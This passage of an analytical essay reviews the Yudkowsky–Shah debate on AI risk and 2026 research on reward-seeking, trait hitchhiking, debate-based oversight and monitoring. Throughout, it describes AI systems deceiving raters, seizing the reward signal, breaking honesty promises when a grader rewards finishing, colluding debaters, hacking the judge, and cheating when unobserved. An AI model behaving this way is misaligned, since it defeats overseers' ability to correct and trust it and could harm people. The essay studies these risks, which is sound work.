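The charge is fair to most of that day's exchange. Knowing what an AI with bad goals could do does not help anyone work out whether a capable AI will have bad goals. But Yudkowsky had hinted at a better answer. He had suggested that a system might predict well because it pursues dozens of small goals that together lead to good predictions, and that as it grows these could merge into one goal that is no longer about prediction. A week earlier, he had also brought up natural selection. Shah had agreed then that this was a fundamental problem, but called it "something that could go wrong, as opposed to something that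 almost certainly goes wrong".

### Evolution and human error

Yudkowsky returned to the question some time later because he was unhappy to leave it open. He gave two classes of reason.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons was a fuller version of the evolution argument. Natural selection selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives passed on. It produced creatures that wanted food, sex and status, which increased fitness in their environment. Their descendants became capable enough to build Moon rockets, but they weren't trying to maximise their genetic fitness when they built them. Yudkowsky similarly expects gradient descent to produce planners whose goals happen to match the training objective in the training environment. He expects their ability to plan to carry over to new environments much better than the match between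 their goals and the objective does.

The other concerned the ratings. People who judge replies or videos make systematic mistakes, such as treating a loss differently from an equal gain. If the AI learns exactly what produces its ratings, it learns the mistakes too. The email assistant would learn that flattery raises its score. A superintelligence could test whether deceiving its raters also raises the score, and would correctly conclude that it does. It would also correctly conclude that it could raise the score by bypassing the raters and taking control of the signal. So even an AI that had learned the objective perfectly would kill people.

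In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares restated the evolution argument for general readers. They wrote that companies grow AI systems more than they design them, so nobody chooses what goals a system ends up with. One of their examples is the human taste for sugar, which evolved because it led people to energy. People now satisfy it with sucralose, which provides none.

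These arguments rule out the idea that training simply installs the objective, and the idea that installing it would be enough. They don't rule out the outcome Shah cares about, in which the AI learns what the raters were trying to express and treats their mistakes as mistakes. Yudkowsky had proposed something like this around 2001 and had never found a reliable way to do it, but that doesn't show that training will fail to produce such an AI.

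The evolution argument rests on a single case that differs from AI training in ways that matter. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have made them desire, while a language model learns human concepts before anyone rates its replies. Developers can also inspect a partly trained AI and change the test, at least for faults they notice, which natural selection could not do with humans. The human case does show that a mind can become vastly more capable without its goals coming to match what it was selected for, and this is enough for a serious risk. Near-certainty would also require that almost every goal that narrowly misses the intended one is lethal, and that nothing in training favours the intended goal over its rivals. Yudkowsky gave no measure of either.

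### What training has been found to favour

Yudkowsky thought an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, might help. Redwood was trying to teach a model to keep violence out of the stories it wrote. He hoped Redwood could then vary the kinds of text enough to see all, or even 10%, of what the model had learned "instead of 'nonviolence'".

Ziegler and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, paid people to find injuries that it missed, and trained it again on what they found. This roughly doubled the time a person needed to find another miss, from 20 to 44 minutes without a software tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with one. The classifier had evidently learned something other than the intended rule, and the extra training brought it closer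 to that rule but not all the way. The experiment measured how hard the misses were to find, but it did not produce the general description Yudkowsky had hoped for of what the classifier had learned instead.

By late 2026, researchers could measure more directly how training spreads traits that nobody asked for. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for it, which turned out to be one that biologists already used for natural selection, the Price equation:

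ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

T is the average amount of some trait in a model's answers, s is how much of the trait a particular answer shows, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The last term is zero when an answer's score for the trait stays fixed, as it does for flattery. The remaining term is a covariance, so a trait becomes more common if training makes the answers that show it more likely, even if the reward has nothing to do with the trait.

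Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. This is a small, clean example of what Yudkowsky described, because following the user had only coincided with being right. But the equation applies equally to good and bad traits. In a simpler simulation, a trait that went with lower reward declined, and a trait that never appeared in any answer could not spread.

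Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down the change in a trait during reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, into training pressures, so that researchers can measure which of them makes a misaligned trait more common. The team tested it on several models and training set-ups. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes a model more likely to adopt the strategy of working out what earns reward and doing that. If real training works this way, that would count against the idea that developers can give a model the right goal by training it on a wider range of situations.

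Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for that strategy in a real system. A model with this strategy usually behaves just like one that does what its developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers put these claims in training documents because a model might disbelieve them in its instructions, or recognise them as a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

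They ran this on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the late versions also sided more with the grader against users and developers, while their choices between other parties changed little. In a separate open model, training that encouraged cheating for reward raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 points to 86.

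This result supports Yudkowsky's argument about ratings better than his argument from evolution. The late o3 tracked what the grader would reward, much as if humans had understood genetic fitness and pursued it, rather than picking up an arbitrary goal that happened to correlate with reward. That may be no safer, since nobody knows what such a model does when no grader is watching, and it could be seeking the grader's approval for the sake of some further goal. Such a model can also look perfectly well behaved. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but refrains because it expects a grader to catch it. Training cannot penalise this motive, because the behaviour earns full marks.

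The effect may not be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it for a course project and did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One project on one model is weak evidence against the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that such training always produces reward-seekers.

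Some evidence also suggests that corrigible behaviour can carry over to situations outside training. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI researchers trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded truthfulness, corrigibility and similar traits, and the models improved on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this with a small open model from OpenAI. The traits carried over to subjects outside the training, and the model became better at resisting prompts to play a malicious character. The results were much weaker on other models, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute partly to the quality of their training data.

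These are all weak-safe domains, where Yudkowsky would expect training to work. In the chat, Soares gave three reasons why a young, weak AI might accept correction: it might be corrigible, it might be pursuing what is good and happen to agree, or it might have some other goal and calculate that resisting would only get it switched off. Any of these AIs could score well on a test of corrigibility.

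## Why Shah thinks survival is more likely

Shah and Yudkowsky agreed that good behaviour in tests cannot guarantee that a powerful AI is safe, because such behaviour can have several explanations. On 7 November Shah said that he usually agreed when Yudkowsky or Soares said that a problem had to be solved to guarantee safety. But he did not conclude that without a solution "we're near-certainly dead". He thought most of the proposals they discussed were neither shown to be safe nor overwhelmingly likely to fail.

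Shah had tried to construct a stronger argument for doom and had mostly failed. One argument was that human values are very complicated, but he could answer that a superintelligence will know about them anyway, and that pointing it at them shouldn't take much more information. Another was that developers are just praying for good behaviour to carry over to new situations, but he could answer that it might. He also expected a lot of people to be trying to prevent the disaster. He mentioned, without endorsing it, the uncharitable explanation that Yudkowsky and Soares had a "Murphy bias" and assumed the worst would happen unless somebody had an ironclad argument for safety.

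Yudkowsky thought people were usually biased towards optimism. He cited experiments in which people's forecasts for the expected case were indistinguishable from their forecasts for the best case, while the actual outcome was usually worse than their worst-case forecast. That is a good reason to distrust anybody who expects their own plan to work. Shah made a weaker claim. He thought people might survive through luck, in ways that reflected badly on their civilisation, and that this was less improbable than Yudkowsky's word "miracle" implied. He had also told AI Impacts that he had less faith than MIRI in anyone's ability to prove AI systems safe. Without such proofs, people have to compare probabilities, which they can't work out from the lack of a guarantee alone.

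### Two AIs and a human judge

Shah's most detailed hopeful story began with his response to Yudkowsky's claim that an AI which learned its raters' judgements exactly, mistakes included, would still be fatal. Shah asked why the raters could not have AI help, so that together they would be smarter than the system they supervised. When Yudkowsky asked for something concrete, Shah chose debate, a training method in which two AIs argue for rival answers and a human rewards the more convincing one.

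Each round starts when a person asks a question. Two copies of the same neural network write their answers at the same time and then argue about them. The human judge picks the better answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to favour what the winning copy did. Each copy therefore helps the human evaluate the other.

The first questions are easy, such as proving a theorem or settling a matter of fact. Later ones are more like "is it a good idea to have a minimum wage". By the end, people are asking roughly what to do next to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky suggested that an answer at that stage might be to email a DNA sequence to a certain address, then mix the proteins that arrive by FedEx in salt water at 2 degrees Celsius. Shah agreed that it could be something like that.

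No judge could check such a recipe by looking at it, and trying it out could be fatal. Shah's judges would therefore assess the AIs' reasoning as well as the results of carrying out a plan. If one AI recommends the recipe, the other can attack whichever step seems weakest, and the first has to defend that step with simpler claims, which the other can attack in turn. Shah said that if the training carried over perfectly, a large tree of possible arguments like this should justify every good plan in terms people understand.

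Yudkowsky asked what the humans would do if each AI told them that the other's plan was murderous, even supposing that somebody had already stopped the two from colluding. Shah had himself raised a version of the worry about collusion, since a smart system might notice that it was playing against a copy of itself and decline to compete. He also compared the AI to a student who gets away with plagiarism even though the teacher is cleverer, because the student knows where the essay came from. He thought research could solve such problems, for instance by letting the debaters look into each other's thoughts.

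The argument tree is an answer to Yudkowsky's question only if honest arguments usually beat dishonest ones before a human judge. Shah assumes much of this when he talks about training carrying over perfectly. He was describing a way things could go well and never said developers could count on it.

### Living Zero

Yudkowsky "flatly" disbelieved the scheme because he didn't think a system trained on text would get good enough at engineering for its safety to matter. In his scenario, people fiddle with descendants of GPT-4 but never get them to write out reasoning that leads to interesting new designs. Meanwhile, a more complicated successor to MuZero keeps getting better at designing things, and ends the world. He called this successor Living Zero because it keeps learning throughout its life.

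He argued that gradient descent needs a path of small improvements to follow. Human skill at investigating causes and building things developed through such steps, from mammals learning to reason about space, to hominids chipping flint into hand axes, to children playing with Lego. Scientific writing is only a projection of that skill, and a network trained only on the writing and then rewarded for text that people like may never find the skill itself. He conceded that a network the size of a galaxy, trained with all the energy in the reachable universe, "might find something".

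Shah thought that text training would eventually work, and that it would be very surprising if it needed anything like a galaxy's worth of computing power. He expected people to find some fairly simple scheme, such as imitating a human who is reasoning well, and a way for a network to think longer about harder problems. But he agreed that the crude version of debate he had described was unlikely to keep up with a system like Living Zero.

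By late 2026, Yudkowsky's forecast looks poor on its plainest reading. Language models and their descendants do the most impressive technical work, and no lifelong learner raised on video games has overtaken them. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same month, the evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models now succeed half the time on new, harder tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure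 was about one hour. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, so neither result shows that a model could design nanosystems, but both are hard to reconcile with the idea that models never learn to reason their way to anything new.

Yudkowsky had cautioned, however, that fairly small changes to the architecture might produce something that was no longer just a giant stack of transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, even if its makers called it GPT-5. In that case, he said, "bets might be off".

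Today's models differ from the text-only case more in their training than in their basic architecture. Developers still start by training a network to predict text, but they add images and then a lot of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they also run code, use other software and see the results. When a program fails its tests or a checker rejects a proof, the model gets feedback that doesn't depend on a human reader's preferences. So the models learn partly from the results of their own actions, as MuZero did.

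The caveat therefore partly excuses the mistaken prediction, though it was about architecture and most of the change has been in training. Shah's guesses about imitating good reasoning and thinking for longer have held up better. But Yudkowsky also said that a system changed in this way would go wrong as Living Zero does, because it would be learning the more powerful and dangerous kind of work. His mistake about which systems would get there first isn't evidence about what goals those systems will have.

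### Planning inside a predictor

Shah then asked Yudkowsky what would fail next if text training did work and whatever the AI learned in debate carried over. Yudkowsky asked what the network would then contain. A person who writes about orbital mechanics has had to think hard about hypotheses, notice where they fail and adjust them, and might even invent calculus to do so. If the AI produces equally good science, he asked, does it contain "a little goal-oriented mind" that works the same way, or something else that nobody has described?

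Shah accepted that an AGI would do something similar, and he rejected the idea that such a system would be safe because its training only rewarded prediction. He asked why its final goal would be a bad one, which led to his complaint that the argument was circular. He also realised that his question about the next failure made no sense to Yudkowsky, because if dangerous planning produces the useful work, supposing that the planning stays harmless assumes the problem away. Yudkowsky agreed ("Well YES").

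### How hard is the AI trying?

After MIRI published the log, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenged Shah's debate story. He argued that if the debaters plan in order to win, they will probably think of breaking out and hacking the judge, and if they don't plan, they will be too weak to carry out a pivotal act. Shah replied that his debaters would not be "trying" to win in a sense strong enough to include taking over the world. He said that people don't try that hard either, yet they are very capable. Byrnes later agreed that he had left out the possibility that an AI could try to win within the spirit of the rules.

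Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought there was no sharp boundary between weak and strong trying. Someone in an argument about gun control might get angry, think about which reply would work best, or, at the extreme, take over the world to make sure of winning. Except perhaps for getting angry, these are all searches for a way to get what the person wants. They differ in how many strategies the person considers and how well the person chooses among them.

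Shah agreed that these cases lie on a continuum, but he didn't see why AI would have to reach the far end before it could help. In his story, developers scale up their systems and use plain debate, without even inspecting the networks. The AIs happen to become strategic in the milder way first. While still at that stage, they become good enough to set up a stable system for governing AI, or to do better alignment research than any human and find a solution that people have good reason to trust.

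One commenter objected that humans already try in this milder way and can do neither of those things. Shah agreed that no single human can, but argued that a search can improve by choosing better among the same kinds of plan, without considering wilder ones. A chess grandmaster, for example, beats a beginner by finding better moves, without considering plans such as drugging the opponent. Shah found it plausible that AI would improve more in this way than by considering wilder plans. He stressed that he was describing a possibility that current knowledge did not rule out, not making a prediction.

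Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's research agents did useful alignment work without any plan to take over. But Claude attacked real computer systems, which shows that models can take actions nobody intended even when they are far from able to govern AI development. Claude mistook the systems for simulations, so this is a weak example of the extreme strategies that worried Byrnes.

Shah gave two sets of figures in this discussion that refer to different things. In his story, humanity "covers itself in shame" by accepting a huge risk of extinction, "e.g. 5%", and survives anyway. The 5% was an example of what he would count as a huge risk, not a forecast.

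The other figures were Shah's estimate for the debate story itself. Byrnes had argued that plain debate would more likely than not produce an AI with destructive motives. He reasoned that the training rewards some aspect of winning, and nothing in it makes the AI care about a takeover either way, just as people don't care whether the pebbles on a pavement lie an even number of centimetres apart. If a takeover would get the AI more of what it does care about, it has a reason to attempt one. Shah replied that a 50% chance of doom in this story, or maybe 30%, seemed plausible to him, but that the number was "very unstable". Neither figure was his overall estimate of the risk from AI, and even the higher one leaves a 50% chance of survival with a method he thought developers could improve.

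### Do the optimists' hopes fit together?

Yudkowsky was suspicious of hopeful stories in general. He compared people who tell them to alchemists who hope for a metal that shines like gold, is as hard as steel and heals itself like living tissue. They can hope for any combination as long as they don't know what produces each property. He thought that any consistent account of the underlying mechanisms would lead to a less optimistic forecast.

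A commenter named Vaniver discussed this in the thread MIRI opened when it published the log. Yudkowsky often spoke of his "mainline", the course of events he mainly expected. To Vaniver, everything Yudkowsky said seemed to come from a single coherent picture, while other people seemed to say things that were merely not absurd.

Shah replied in the same MIRI thread that he had a probability distribution over many possible futures. When he said something might happen, he meant that a non-trivial share of the distribution included it, and he saw no reason to round a 5% possibility down to zero. He had a mainline about whether the pavement will be wet if it rains, but he couldn't see why anyone should have one about something as complicated as the future of AI.

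Soares wanted optimists to describe in detail at least one future that had all their hoped-for features at once, though he explained that nobody was asking Shah to consider only one future. People cannot picture thousands of futures in full, he argued, so they keep track of separate features and can lose sight of which ones are incompatible. Someone thinking about evenness and oddness might come to believe that they can imagine a number that is both, and pointing out that 14 is even and 7 is odd doesn't show that such a number exists. The researcher John Wentworth argued similarly that one worked example, however unlikely, shows that the features can coexist. Shah agreed that the exercise was very useful and said that his debate story had been an attempt at it.

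Shah and Vaniver then argued about whether multiplying probabilities as if they were independent tends to give an answer that is too high or too low. Half of all whole numbers are even and half are odd, so multiplying gives ½ × ½, or 25%, for numbers that are both, when the true answer is zero. Shah countered with numbers that are even and divisible by 4. Multiplying gives ½ × ¼, or 12.5%, but every number divisible by 4 is even, so the true answer is 25%. The method overestimates when features conflict and underestimates when they go together, and Shah saw no reason to expect one error more than the other.

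His practical example was OpenAI Five, which learned to play the team video game Dota 2 using a standard reinforcement learning method, with some help from extra rewards and varied training conditions. Observers had thought it would need to plan at several levels, cope with hidden information, coordinate with teammates, understand causes and handle an enormous range of possible actions. It had seemed very unlikely that one algorithm would do all of this, but the abilities turned out to be easier to acquire together than expected.

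Vaniver was more interested in what happens when people search for a solution. Someone who gives each number a 25% chance of being both even and odd will think that checking four numbers has a 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%, chance of finding one that is both, although no such number exists. Vaniver also gave the example of cultured meat, where some projections seem to need bioreactors to be both much larger and much smaller. Shah accepted that searching inflates the estimates, and that his method would be too optimistic wherever he had missed a conflict. But he denied that he was coming up with ten schemes, giving each a 10% chance and declaring the problem solved.

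Vaniver's warning applies well to individual alignment proposals, because people notice and promote the ones that look best. It is a good reason to be less confident in any favourite, but it doesn't establish how much less, and OpenAI Five showed that a long list of requirements can make a solvable problem look hopeless. Shah also pointed out that combining only the most optimistic features would give a chance of doom close to zero. His own estimate was already far higher, so the warning did little to show that doom was nearly inevitable.

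### Shah's later views

Many of these disagreements stemmed from different views of how AI improves. In his draft summary of the Ngo debate, Shah had written that he expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to gradually become less shallow until they amounted to the kind of planning Yudkowsky feared. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. The same question came up in December 2022, when Shah discussed his relative optimism with Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture. Leahy thought a core difficulty was that AI's capabilities would jump and its behaviour would then diverge far from what developers intended, whether or not the AI was deceiving anyone.

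Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), which Shah co-wrote, proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model through more robust training and "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge AI, as in the debate story. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access so that it does limited harm even if it is misaligned. This second line resembles the partial measures that Shah hoped in 2021 would hold for long enough.

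He defended this approach in a later post in *rohinmshah's shortform*, responding to the claim that every company's safety plan is to have AI do its "alignment homework". He compared using AI for research to hiring, since he wanted the most competent help he could get and had to guard against work that only looked good. When a critic asked whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence, Shah doubted that it made sense to have what AI safety researchers usually mean by a plan. If he had one, it was to repeatedly forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead and work out how to address them. He thought the paper's defences, mostly the ones aimed at building an aligned model, could scale to superintelligence, but he expected unforeseen problems.

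Shah also anticipated the reply that people get only one try. He agreed that at some point a method has to carry over from AIs that cannot take over to AIs that can, and that developers must have dealt with the problems by then. But he thought the gap between those two kinds of AI was much smaller than the gap between Gemini 3, a Google model of the time, and superintelligence. That is plausible if AI improves in small steps, since the last safe system would then closely resemble the first dangerous one. However, developers may not have much time between steps. METR's November 2026 report found that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year.

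Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, pressed Shah on the comparison with hiring. He asked readers to imagine ten thousand copies of one new employee, each thinking fifty times faster than anyone else, some of whom cheat on their assignments and behave better when they know they are being tested. If a few bad ones end up in charge of recruitment, they could hire more like themselves and eventually push out the founders. Shah replied that human employees also flatter and mislead their managers, and are just better at not getting caught. If AI research assistants had only problems like these, he said, he would be optimistic enough to work on something else. This optimism did not extend to AIs that secretly plot against their developers. He agreed that the evidence so far shouldn't make anyone feel much better about that risk, because the AIs were not yet very capable.
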